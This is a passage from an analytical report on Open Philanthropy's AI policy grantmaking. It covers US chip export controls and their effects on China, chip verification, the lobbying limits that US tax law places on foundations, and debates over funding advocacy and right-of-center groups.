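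Open Philanthropy's money probably helped pay for the study, though no public grant entry names it. The organization was by then funding a good deal of RAND's work on AI, much of it at Jason Matheny's discretion. One of Nevo's co-authors, Jeff Alstott, had helped draft the 2023 executive order. Open Philanthropy also wanted more such work, since its call for proposals includes "cybersecurity for model weights" and gives rewards for finding security flaws in AI systems as another example of a project it might fund.

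### From the reports to the rules

The Commerce Department issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Companies needed a license to export chips above certain performance levels to China, or the machines for making advanced chips, and Americans needed one to help Chinese fabs make advanced chips. Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan, who had both worked at CSET, dealt with chip policy in government, and CSET had published research mapping the supply-chain chokepoints that such a rule relies on. This is the strongest link between Open Philanthropy's grants and a major federal decision.

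It was one of several causes. The first Trump administration had already restricted Huawei in 2019 and extended the restrictions in 2020 to chips that foreign fabs made with American equipment. The most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, were already off limits to China when Khan wrote. The National Security Commission on AI recommended tighter controls on chipmaking tools in 2021, although Matheny was one of its members. Concern about China's military was widespread in both parties, and in the summer of 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act to subsidize American factories. The Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War* treats the two measures together as the start of a new period of competition.

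The rule also went further than the funded research had recommended. Khan had advised denying China the machines but selling it most chips, and the government denied it both. The funder's staff did not ask for this either. Muehlhauser deliberately left hardware export controls off his 2023 list, writing that they had "both pros and cons" and would need constant maintenance by officials who understood the technology.

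The export controls needed updating after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China, and the Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023. Smuggling was another problem. A second CNAS paper (2024), by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, describes how buyers evade the controls through shell companies.

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to close these gaps with a worldwide rule. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, countries such as China and Russia remained barred, and most others faced a cap unless their data centers met security conditions. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. Its links to grantees are looser. Buchanan was still in the White House, and trading access for security resembles the CNAS proposal, but officials were also reacting to chips that reached China through third countries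 and to plans for giant data centers in the Gulf. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It called the rule burdensome and said it insulted dozens of friendly countries. Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start.

About two weeks later, on 28 May, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced that Open Philanthropy was supporting its work on enforcing chip controls. According to IST (2025), the project would investigate why compliance fails and design an enforcement program involving several federal agencies. Open Philanthropy was now paying for advice on making a disputed policy work, which was more direct than its earlier chip work on mapping the supply chain and studying what chips could do.

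The same month, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Several recipients of Open Philanthropy's money had already called for related policies. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, asked the White House to make location checks mandatory, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) asked it for better export control policy and enforcement. Both were responding to a 2025 call for comments on a national AI plan, and the plan, published in July, recommended exploring location checks. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who trained as a physicist, was promoting the idea himself, and news of smuggling had alarmed members of both parties. The bill also differs from the 2024 CNAS proposal, which relied on incentives and put the difficult technical work first.

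The sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China went against the advice of most grantees who had written on the subject. By the measure in US export rules, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, and capped the volume at half of what Nvidia sold to American customers. Nvidia had campaigned for access, and the president was negotiating with China over trade. Chinese officials were meanwhile discouraging their companies from buying the chip.

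Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, writing for CNAS, opposed selling chips outright to Chinese customers and proposed that American companies rent them computing power instead. Renting would let the companies cut off a customer at any time, which they could not do after a sale. The same ability to cut off access had attracted people to compute governance, but the proposal did not prevail.

### Whether the controls slow China or help its industry

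The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* mentions that some people want to tighten export controls to limit China's computing power, while others want to remove them to keep China dependent on American chips. Khan's 2021 paper combined parts of both plans. Like the people who favored selling the H200, he wanted China to depend on American chips, but he thought this dependence would last only if China could not get the machines to make its own.

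The evidence that export controls slow China is strongest for chip production. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, compared with the millions that Nvidia sells. He was defending his agency's policy, but the shortage of chipmaking machines makes a low figure plausible. The founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, said in 2024 that his main problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, which many people took as proof that the controls had failed.

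There is also evidence that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers. In 2025, Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying some of the chips Nvidia made for their market, which left more customers for Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Nvidia's chief executive said the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. He had an interest in saying so, but nobody disputes that the share fell. FAS describes a related effect in older kinds of chips, where China's growing output led the Biden administration to raise tariffs from 25% to 50% in 2024.

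The argument that controls caused China's effort is weaker, since the subsidies Khan described predate the 2022 rule. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips. Before 2022, a Chinese AI developer had little reason to choose a worse domestic chip. Controls on chips gave it one, whereas controls on machines only made domestic chips harder to produce. Khan's original combination would have avoided some of this shift, but it would have let China train larger models in the meantime.

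He also warned that China would try to copy the machines. CSET expected China to need at least a decade to build EUV machines good enough for mass production. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had a prototype in a laboratory, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for working chips. If they are right, CSET's estimate was perhaps only a year or two too long, and the machine controls will have delayed China for most of the time that CSET predicted.

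*Compute Trends* provides a basis for roughly estimating how long chip controls can delay a country. If two countries' training compute doubles every six months, a developer with a quarter of its rival's compute is two doublings, or one year, behind. A developer with a tenth is about 20 months behind. Better algorithms or copied ideas can narrow the gap, so even strict chip controls probably delay a determined country by only a year or two.

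Whether a year or two matters depends on what people do with it. In the 2026 post *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress want to extend the American lead to give the United States more leverage in negotiations and more time to manage the risks of AI systems that do AI research. Danzig's 2018 objection still applies to their proposal, because a government may use the extra time to go faster. They try to answer it by proposing other measures for the same period, including disclosure by AI companies and stronger government expertise.

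### Whether anyone can trust a chip's report

Fist, Khan and colleagues also want the government to speed up the development of verification technology, which would let countries that distrust each other check each other's compliance with an agreement. For this to work, both sides must trust what the chips report.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden means of tracking its location or shutting it down. Nvidia denied it and published a general attack on "kill switches", which it said would help hackers and hostile governments. American politicians had just publicly proposed location tracking, so the regulator's suspicion was not absurd, though it may have wanted a pretext to favor domestic chips. Nvidia softened its position somewhat that December, when it described optional software for customers to monitor their own chips, including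 their location.

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (CNAS, December 2024) had already raised the question of trust by comparing two earlier devices. Apple's Secure Enclave, a module in its phones and computers, protects the owner and has won users' trust. The Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s, had a built-in back door that let officials read private data. Whether an AI chip is more like the Secure Enclave or the Clipper chip depends on its design and on who holds the keys, and a Chinese buyer has no reason to trust Washington's assurances about either.

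Technical doubts have also grown. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors. With those keys they could also fake the security reports that Nvidia's AI chips rely on. The attack requires physical access, which makes it a remote risk for cloud customers, but a smuggler would already have that access. It confirms the earlier warning that commercial security features need strengthening before anyone uses them against a chip's owner.

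Tampering could happen even earlier, in the factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the known ways of detecting it, from a chip's design through its manufacture, and found that none gives enough protection on its own. Withers also co-wrote the 2024 proposal. The paper recommends several overlapping defenses, which would cost more and take longer than the software updates that were supposed to come first.

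A location check that stopped 90% of smugglers would still be a large improvement on paperwork, because the government only needs to raise the cost of diverting chips. Verifying an arms agreement is harder, since a single undetected cluster of chips could be enough to violate it. Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think their design's most distinctive advantages are in international governance, where a special processor beside the AI chip would prove what the chip had done and limit what it could do next. But China would have to accept the same hardware that American lawmakers want to use to enforce sanctions against it, and each new bill that presents the checks as a weapon against Chinese buyers makes that less likely.

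## Research or lobbying: what the law allows and what was funded

The Commerce Department wrote the 2022 chip controls without a vote in Congress, so a think tank that urged officials to adopt them was not lobbying under US tax law, though one that urged senators to pass the Chip Security Act may have been. The difference matters because Good Ventures, as a private foundation, would owe a penalty tax on lobbying. But a foundation still has several lawful ways to support a group that lobbies.

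### What counts as lobbying

Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes a private foundation 20% of any amount it spends on trying to influence legislation. A manager who knowingly agreed to the payment owes another 5%, up to $10,000. If the foundation does not correct the mistake, for example by recovering the money, it owes a further tax equal to the whole amount, so in practice the rule is close to a ban.

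The ban covers less than the everyday meaning of "lobbying". The federal regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR) defines two kinds. *Direct lobbying* is a communication with a legislator, a legislator's employee, or another official who helps write legislation. It must refer to specific legislation and express a view on it. *Grassroots lobbying* addresses the public and must also encourage readers to act, which includes telling them to contact a legislator, printing the legislator's telephone number, supplying a petition, or naming undecided legislators.

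A newsletter can therefore praise a pending bill and recommend its passage without lobbying, provided it doesn't encourage readers to act on it. If the editor sends the same opinion to a senator's aide, that may be direct lobbying. "Specific legislation" can include a proposal not yet introduced as a bill. But a paper on a general problem that recommends no particular measure isn't lobbying, even if its author hands it to a legislator.

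Much of what think tanks write about bills does not count as lobbying because of an exception for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), such a study may take a side if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. In the regulation's examples, a report that weighs the costs and benefits and concludes that lawmakers should regulate pesticides promptly qualifies, but a "fact sheet" that supports pending bills and omits the contrary evidence does not. Even a fair study loses the exception if it ends by telling readers to write to undecided committee members.

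In 2025, the Institute for Law & AI wrote memos about the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which are the kind of work this exception covers. If the memos set out the law fairly, the institute probably did not have to count them as lobbying.

The cost of a report may count as grassroots lobbying if a charity later mails it to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to write to their senators. The charity can avoid this by first distributing the report widely without the letter. Even if it doesn't, only costs from the six months before the mailing count. The foundation that paid for the report owes tax only if its own main purpose in funding it was lobbying, or if it knew or should have known that lobbying was the charity's main purpose in producing it.

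Another exception covers technical advice to a legislative body that asks for it in writing. The request must come from a committee or the whole body, and every member must be able to see the answer. The expert may then give opinions if the committee requested them or if they relate directly to the subject. A call from a senator's staff or a signed letter from one senator doesn't qualify. A witness can therefore endorse a bill when the committee has asked in writing for views on it, but a group that submits the same testimony without being asked is lobbying.

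### Agency rules and executive orders

Legislation means action by Congress, a state legislature, a local council or the voters in a referendum. That excludes agencies and the president, so trying to influence their own decisions isn't lobbying. In one of the regulation's examples, a state passes a law requiring day care providers to have licenses, and an organization then sends the responsible agency a detailed draft of the rules. Neither that letter nor one asking a congresswoman to write to an agency about its proposed regulations is lobbying. A Senate vote on a nominee does count as legislation, so a group that sends a senator a report against a Supreme Court nominee may be lobbying.

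The tax rule on lobbying therefore did not cover RAND's help in drafting the 2023 executive order, regardless of who paid for it. It also did not cover CSET's advice to the Biden administration on outbound investment or the comments that think tanks submitted on the 2025 national AI plan.

The tax on lobbying penalizes campaigning for a statute, which gives a private foundation a reason to prefer work on executive action. The best-documented federal results of Open Philanthropy's grants, the chip controls and the 2023 reporting requirements, were both executive actions. Such actions are easier to undo than a statute, and President Trump undid the 2023 order and the worldwide chip rule. The tax probably only partly explains the focus on executive action, since Congress passed little AI legislation in these years and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department were ready to act.

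### Working out the limits

Under the IRS's *Specific project grants* rule, a foundation may fund a project that includes lobbying if it doesn't earmark its money for lobbying and gives no more than the rest of the project costs. For example, if a charity's one-year project will cost $1 million, including $150,000 budgeted for lobbying, the foundation may give up to $850,000. If it gives the full $1 million, it owes a 20% tax on the extra $150,000, or $30,000, and a manager who knowingly approved it owes 5%, or $7,500.

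The limit applies to each foundation separately. Two foundations could give $500,000 each and together pay for the whole project, including the lobbying, without owing any tax.

For projects longer than a year, the foundation must also consider timing. Suppose the same project takes two years at $500,000 a year, with $25,000 of lobbying in the first year and $125,000 in the second, when the bill comes to a vote. The non-lobbying budget is $475,000 in the first year and $375,000 in the second. A foundation giving $850,000 may count either what it actually pays each year or an equal share for each year. If it pays $475,000 and then $375,000, and counts actual payments, it owes no tax. If it divides the grant equally, it counts $425,000 in the second year, which is $50,000 over that year's limit.

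The foundation may rely on the charity's budget unless it has reason to doubt the figures. The grant agreement does not have to forbid lobbying. Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023), a guide for foundations, notes that many people wrongly think it does.

According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation generally owes no tax if a charity spends an unrestricted grant on lobbying, even if the charity had told the foundation that it lobbied. This applies only if the foundation did not earmark the money for lobbying, and an oral agreement counts as earmarking.

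The main limit then falls on the charity. Most public charities can choose a fixed ceiling under section 501(h) of the tax code by filing a one-page form. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the formula. For a charity that spends $3 million a year, the ceiling is $225,000 plus 5% of the amount above $1.5 million:

$225,000 + 0.05 × $1,500,000 = $300,000

Grassroots lobbying may take up at most a quarter of the ceiling, according to Political Law Briefing (2026), which makes $75,000 here.

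| Charity's yearly spending | Lobbying ceiling | Share of spending | Grassroots part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | 15% | $56,250 |
| $3 million | $300,000 | 10% | $75,000 |
| $17 million | $1,000,000 | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $470 million | $1,000,000 | 0.2% | $250,000 |

A charity that exceeds its lobbying ceiling pays a 25% tax on the excess. A charity with a $3 million budget and a $300,000 ceiling would therefore owe $25,000 if it spent $400,000 on lobbying. A charity that lobbies excessively over a four-year period may also lose its tax exemption. Charities that don't choose the ceiling must keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of their work, a test with no fixed number.

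Foundations could therefore pay the $3 million charity's whole budget through general support, and the charity could spend $300,000 of that money on lobbying without anyone being taxed for it. The other $2.7 million could go to reports, briefings on general problems and comments on agency rules. Small groups benefit most, because the lobbying limit is a smaller share of spending for larger groups. The organization in the last row of the table is roughly the size of RAND.

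Alliance for Justice explains that a foundation's grant to one program within a larger institution must follow the project rule, whatever the grant is called. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants to CSET, which is part of Georgetown University, were for "general support". If Good Ventures paid them, it had to consider CSET's lobbying budget. That would have been easy, since CSET says it does not lobby.

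### What the Action Fund adds

The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, as a 501(c)(4) organization, is not subject to these limits on lobbying. It can hire lobbyists, pay for a campaign on a single bill, and give other 501(c)(4) groups money to lobby with. Good Ventures can also fund such groups, but only for work other than lobbying. According to an IRS letter, a foundation must forbid lobbying in its grant agreement when the recipient is not a public charity.

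Gifts to the Action Fund are not tax-deductible, and Good Ventures cannot pay for the fund's lobbying. Moskovitz and Tuna have to use money they haven't already put into the foundation, or find other donors.

Most of the Action Fund's known spending has gone to causes other than AI. InfluenceWatch's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a profile from the conservative Capital Research Center, lists total expenses of $77.5 million in 2023. Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists 29 grants totaling $16.8 million for 2024, about half of its figure for 2023. According to Impala, another database of grantmakers, 53% of the Action Fund's recorded grants went to two recipients, the Accountable Justice Action Fund and Breakthrough Energy Action, which work on criminal justice and energy respectively. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists several million dollars each for housing groups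 in California, a ballot initiative on pandemics, and advocacy against malnutrition.

*AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an assessment that Americans for Responsible Innovation had received large grants from Open Philanthropy for both its 501(c)(4) and its charitable work. It gives no amounts. The Action Fund is the obvious source of the 501(c)(4) grants, although the quotation does not name it.

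AI Analytics' *Open Philanthropy Policy Fund*, compiled from IRS data, lists a second 501(c)(4) at the same Palo Alto address, with a ruling date of January 2026. The page shows no revenue or assets for the fund, so outsiders cannot yet tell what it will do.

### Whether the Action Fund has lobbied on AI

Lobbying firms must report their clients, fees and subjects to Congress every quarter, and the Senate publishes the reports. This disclosure law defines lobbying more broadly than the tax code does and includes many contacts with executive officials. According to InfluenceWatch, the Action Fund first hired lobbyists in 2021, to seek more federal spending on pandemic prevention and to work on rapid COVID-19 tests.

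Open Philanthropy Action Fund's later lobbying reports come from Kyle House Group, a Washington lobbying firm. In the first quarter of 2025, Kyle House Group (2025) reported $110,000 for "education and advocacy regarding U.S. foreign assistance policies and programs", with contacts in both houses of Congress and the State Department. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists three bills for an earlier period. Two fund the State Department and foreign operations, and none is an AI bill. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $982,500 contract for the firm to advise on global aid policy and advocate for some aid goals in the United States.

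Two more reports, for the second quarter of 2026, each disclosed $110,000 and gave no area of interest, according to Legis1, a political data service. They are more likely to concern foreign aid than AI, because the firm, the fee and at least three of the four lobbyists match the 2025 report on aid. Legis1 connected them with AI because the organization funds PhD students in the field and has published its views on the safety of transformative AI, but that is weak evidence of what the lobbying covered. Firms sometimes file corrected versions of their reports, so the two may not add up to $220,000.

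The Senate database therefore gives no good evidence that the Action Fund has hired anyone to lobby on AI. It also doesn't show whether the Action Fund has paid for AI lobbying, because a grant to an advocacy group would not appear in these reports as the Action Fund's own lobbying.

### Grants close to advocacy

One grant close to advocacy is Open Philanthropy's $3 million in general support for the Center for Responsible Innovation, whose work includes "issue promotion". The center is the charitable counterpart of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned in 2026 against the Great American AI Act's override of state laws. Such pairs are common in Washington. The charity can take foundation money and tax-deductible gifts for research and teaching, and the 501(c)(4) can lobby.

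The grant comes to $1.5 million a year for two years. If the center had no other spending and had chosen the fixed ceiling, it could have spent up to $225,000 of the grant on lobbying each year, and Good Ventures could have funded that lobbying without owing tax. The center could have used the rest to promote AI as an issue in ways the regulation does not count as lobbying, such as explaining the risks of AI to legislators without recommending a bill.

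Two smaller grants had an openly political purpose. The Foundation for American Innovation received $552,500 for "AI Safety Policy Advocacy", and Good Ancestors received $580,236 for its Australian campaign. Together with the $3 million, they total $4.1 million, equal to about 5% of the $79 million that CNAS, RAND, Horizon and the other Washington institutions counted earlier received from 2022 to 2025. The true percentage is higher, because the total excludes whatever Americans for Responsible Innovation received for its 501(c)(4) work.

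### The argument that advocacy got too little

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), announced that the center would have to close unless it found money within 30 days. CAIP's mission was to "directly convince Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation", and it had not been able to get further funding from "traditional donors". It closed later that year.

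CAIP had promoted a model bill under which frontier developers would need a license and independent auditors would evaluate their systems. The bill also covered hardware security, liability and emergency powers, and it resembled several of the ideas Muehlhauser had published in 2023. CAIP offered offices that found the bill too ambitious smaller proposals on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning by frontier developers. It reported 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years and said that offices had accepted its edits to three draft bills.

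Green-Lowe's case for such work began with Congress, which he thought was the only institution that could reliably overrule the largest AI companies and make lasting decisions. He estimated that an average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. A good proposal in a think tank report will rarely reach them unless someone brings it to the office and explains it. Yet by his count of full-time staff, AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and others at CAIP thought five to one was more realistic.

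The revocation of the 2023 executive order in 2025 supports his point about lasting decisions. His claim that only Congress matters is weaker, since California passed SB 53 in 2025 and developers have to follow it.

Green-Lowe's staff count is harder to interpret. It presumably includes as researchers both a RAND scientist who helps draft an executive order and a lawyer who briefs Senate aides on a moratorium, although both do much of what he wanted advocates to do. The shortage of people who talk to officials is therefore probably smaller than his three-to-one ratio of researchers to advocates suggests. The shortage of people who will push for a particular bill may be larger, because CSET does not lobby and CNAS takes no institutional positions. Nobody has shown what the right ratio would be, and Green-Lowe was raising money when he published his count.

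### The case for research

The original reason for putting research first was uncertainty about whether trying to influence policy would help or do harm, and this is still a reason to favor research. A poor study usually just wastes money, while a poor campaign can leave a bad law in place or turn one party against AI governance.

Advocates also need specific proposals, and none of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas was ready for a government to adopt in 2023. CAIP drafted its own bills to meet this need, but a small staff that also holds four meetings a week has little time to test a licensing scheme against the objections of lawyers, engineers and companies.

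Some funders also worried that weak groups would use up the attention that better ones needed. Green-Lowe's own estimate makes this worry more plausible, because if a staffer has only 20 minutes a year for AI, one bad meeting may take all of it. CAIP answered that a good meeting makes the next one easier to get. Representative Bill Foster spoke at CAIP's demonstration day for AI risks and later attended other events on AI safety, but he was already one of the most technically informed members of Congress and might have attended them anyway.

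CAIP's closure is not strong evidence that funders were biased against advocacy. Its staff acknowledged that it had hired too quickly and put some people in the wrong jobs, that two founding team members had left early, and that they did not really know how much effect the center had had. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety, supported it more than once, and the staff knew of no funder that had rejected it without at least a brief evaluation.

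Even so, the argument for funding research over lobbying had weakened by 2025. That October, Berger and Oehlsen praised SB 53 and a federal bill by name, so Open Philanthropy's leaders now had policies they thought would help. The tax rules were not a sufficient reason to hold back either, because general support can pay for some lobbying and the Action Fund can pay for the rest. The remaining reason was that few groups could be trusted not to do damage. That is a respectable reason, but Open Philanthropy had helped Horizon's founder build an organization from nothing and could have done the same for an advocacy group.

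The forum discussion for individual donors covers seven advocacy groups and lists an Open Philanthropy grant for only one, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Five of the other six were seeking funding, including the Center for AI Safety's action fund. One participant thought that some gifts to politicians and political action committees would do five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups.

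### Lobbyists and election money in 2026

Companies have meanwhile put far more people and money into AI policy. *Generative Influence*, a study of disclosure reports by the consumer group Public Citizen, counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. That was 168% more than in 2022, which implies about 1,300 that year. Many probably represent companies that use AI or sell power to data centers and have no position on frontier models.

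Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported in February that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and others had put $50 million into Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favor lighter regulation. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on election advertising.

Public First Action, on the other side, is a 501(c)(4) that supports AI safeguards and funds three super PACs. Anthropic gave it $20 million on condition that none of the money be used to influence federal elections. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action gave the super PACs must have come from other donors, whom it has not named. Leading the Future publishes its donors but also funds a 501(c)(4)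 that does not. Transformer does not connect any of the money to Coefficient Giving.

Good Ventures and the think tanks it supports could not join this contest, because federal tax law bars charities from taking any part in political campaigns, though it allows them some lobbying, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022). The Action Fund could take part to some extent. According to InfluenceWatch, it gave $2 million in 2018 and 2019 to a PAC concerned with criminal justice. But its budget would have limited effect, since Anthropic's one gift to Public First Action was larger than the Action Fund's total giving in 2024.

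## Choosing grantees across party lines

In elections, Moskovitz and Tuna give mainly to Democrats, but a federal law on AI would need Republican votes too. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Republicans won 53 seats in the 2024 elections, so they also need at least seven senators from the other side. Budget bills are exempt, which is probably why supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws put it in one. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

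Support from both parties also makes a policy last longer. Repealing a statute takes the same 60 votes, while a president can cancel a predecessor's order without Congress, as Trump did with the 2023 order on AI. The 2022 controls on chipmaking machines also came from the executive branch, but they had backers in both parties and outlasted the administration that wrote them.

In their October 2025 essay, Berger and Oehlsen made bipartisan work one of the three principles that guide the AI program. They called it a mistake to try to pull safety "into straightforward partisan frames," because everyone gains from avoiding a catastrophe and American policymaking requires support from both parties.

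Muehlhauser had given a further reason a year earlier, in November 2024. Posting as lukeprog (2024) in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he wrote that most people in AI governance, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded them, were personally left of center and had mostly left-of-center contacts. He therefore considered work aimed at conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected.

A funder can meet the bipartisan commitment by supporting nonpartisan groups that brief both parties, and most of Open Philanthropy's policy money went to such groups. But unlike them, a group inside the conservative movement can approach Republican offices as an ally and defend a safety measure in terms conservatives accept, as long as it keeps its standing in the movement.

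### The Foundation for American Innovation

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is the clearest example among the AI grantees. According to its *About Us* page, it started in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, later became the Lincoln Network, and took its present name in 2023. Its offices are now beside the Capitol. FAI's donation page lists the Bradley and Sarah Scaife foundations and the Searle Freedom Trust among its major supporters, all longtime backers of conservative causes.

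Samuel Hammond, FAI's chief economist, began the group's advocacy on AI safety in April 2023, according to *The Big Nonprofits Post* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. (Mowshowitz has helped another donor group, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, choose its grantees.) Two months later, Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 for FAI's "policy research and advocacy intended to improve AI safety". The grant supported work that a conservative group had already started, which makes it harder to argue that FAI got the idea from Open Philanthropy's money.

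Open Philanthropy followed this with an exit grant of $423,500. The two grants total $976,000, about a quarter of FAI's 2024 operating budget, which Impala's *The Foundation for American Innovation* puts at around $3.7 million. The exit grant would have covered the whole organization's costs for about six weeks, although AI safety was only part of its work. The Center for AI Safety's exit grant covered about a year.

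Open Philanthropy's entry for the exit grant mentions the June 2023 award and describes the new money as operational support, but gives no reason for leaving. The grant came after June 2023 and, because the entry uses Open Philanthropy's old name, presumably before November 2025. The public record doesn't settle why Open Philanthropy stopped funding FAI. Good Ventures may not have wanted to pay for conservative advocacy. It was withdrawing from several areas in 2024 to concentrate on work that its leaders felt more committed to and had time for. But the Center for AI Safety, which is not a conservative group, also got an exit grant, and Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that most of the guesses he had seen about why Open Philanthropy turned someone down were wrong.

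FAI kept working on AI after the first grant. Hammond publicly opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Dean Ball, a leading opponent of SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 AI bill, joined FAI after working at the White House. Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, praised the group's work on compute governance and its ability to "speak to the Republican side of the aisle in the R's native language". He wrote that few others can do this because influencing AI policy from the right requires staying accepted there, so Hammond and Ball will sometimes take positions that AI safety donors dislike.

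Zvi had many disagreements with both men and still placed FAI high on his list. He based his confidence partly on what he called "private reasons" to think FAI effective, which readers cannot check. The public evidence is that FAI's staff took a safety-minded position on the moratorium when many in their party wanted it. This counts in FAI's favor, but with 99 votes against the moratorium, no single group's opposition can have decided the result.

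### Whether Good Ventures refused to fund the right

In 2024 Oliver Habryka, whose organization Lightcone runs the forum LessWrong, claimed that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund any policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He blamed Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party, and thought that groups that depended on Open Philanthropy's funding would avoid conservatives for fear of losing it. He was not a neutral observer, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding some of Lightcone's projects.

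Zvi's advice to donors was milder. He wrote that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which he valued partly for its Republican contacts, would benefit from money "fully distinct from OpenPhil". This implies that Open Philanthropy's name is a handicap in some Republican offices, but it doesn't show that Good Ventures refused to fund anyone.

Muehlhauser responded to Habryka's claim in the discussion under *lukeprog's quick takes*. He confirmed that Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy", but did not specify which kinds. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, but thought they were far from an aversion to anything slightly right of center. Good Ventures still funded plenty of work that engaged with Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships. He said that Open Philanthropy also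 regularly recommended right-of-center projects to other donors.

The June 2023 grant to FAI is also evidence against the broad version of the claim, but weaker evidence than it seems. Open Philanthropy "recommended" the grant, and the entry does not name the funder. Good Ventures may also have changed its mind after 2023.

Good Ventures has since loosened the restriction, which confirms that it existed. On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy, case by case for the time being. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a large change, because it was already working with more donors who could fund such grants.

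So Habryka was right that the couple's foundation had declined part of this work, but wrong that Open Philanthropy avoided all of it. He and Muehlhauser disagreed mainly about how much the gap mattered. Muehlhauser wrote that good projects were in short supply, not money. He said his team had searched for years and found only a few right-of-center projects that it thought would reduce catastrophic risk enough to justify a grant, though millions of dollars, "maybe tens of millions", were available for them. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do such work, partly because of its own earlier choices. He added that other donors turned down most of its recommendations, so a founder who wanted to work with conservatives had good reason to expect less money.

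Muehlhauser had acknowledged the refusals but said that recommended groups often got funded anyway. These statements can both be true. If five donors each have a 30% chance of funding a project and decide independently, each will probably refuse, but the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The chance is lower if the donors share the same doubts, which is likely when all of them take advice from the same staff. A donor who accepts may also give less than Good Ventures would have. A founder would still have had some reason for Habryka's pessimism, but less than the refusal rate suggests.

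They also disagreed about how much of the funding came from Good Ventures. Habryka estimated that it supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced across all causes. Muehlhauser denied this, especially for his own team, and Habryka conceded that the share might be much lower in AI governance. By 2025 his estimate for all causes was too high, since outside donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that the organization directed that year.

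### Sorting the grantees by leaning

Open Philanthropy hasn't published a count of its AI policy grantees by political leaning, and it seems no one else has either. In 2024, Habryka tried a count across all causes by giving a language model the 151 grants that Open Philanthropy had published since that January. The model found no right-of-center American think tank among the grantees. It labeled 11 grants, worth $6.4 million or about 4% of the money, as left-of-center policy work, and none of these concerned AI. They included grants to a trade association for plant-based food, a health charity associated with the Clinton family and two groups that want more housing built. Another participant pointed out that people on both sides of politics support housing construction.

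A count limited to American AI policy is more useful here. The table covers the 12 organizations in that field whose award amounts are public and that Open Philanthropy funded mainly for policy work. Each group's political leaning is based on how it describes itself or, if that is uninformative, on its donors and leaders. Open Philanthropy's own grants are not counted as evidence. InfluenceWatch, a project of the conservative Capital Research Center, calls Open Philanthropy "left-leaning", so counting those grants would place every group in the table on the left by definition.

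| Leaning | Recipients | Known awards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of center | FAI | $1.0 million | 0.5% |
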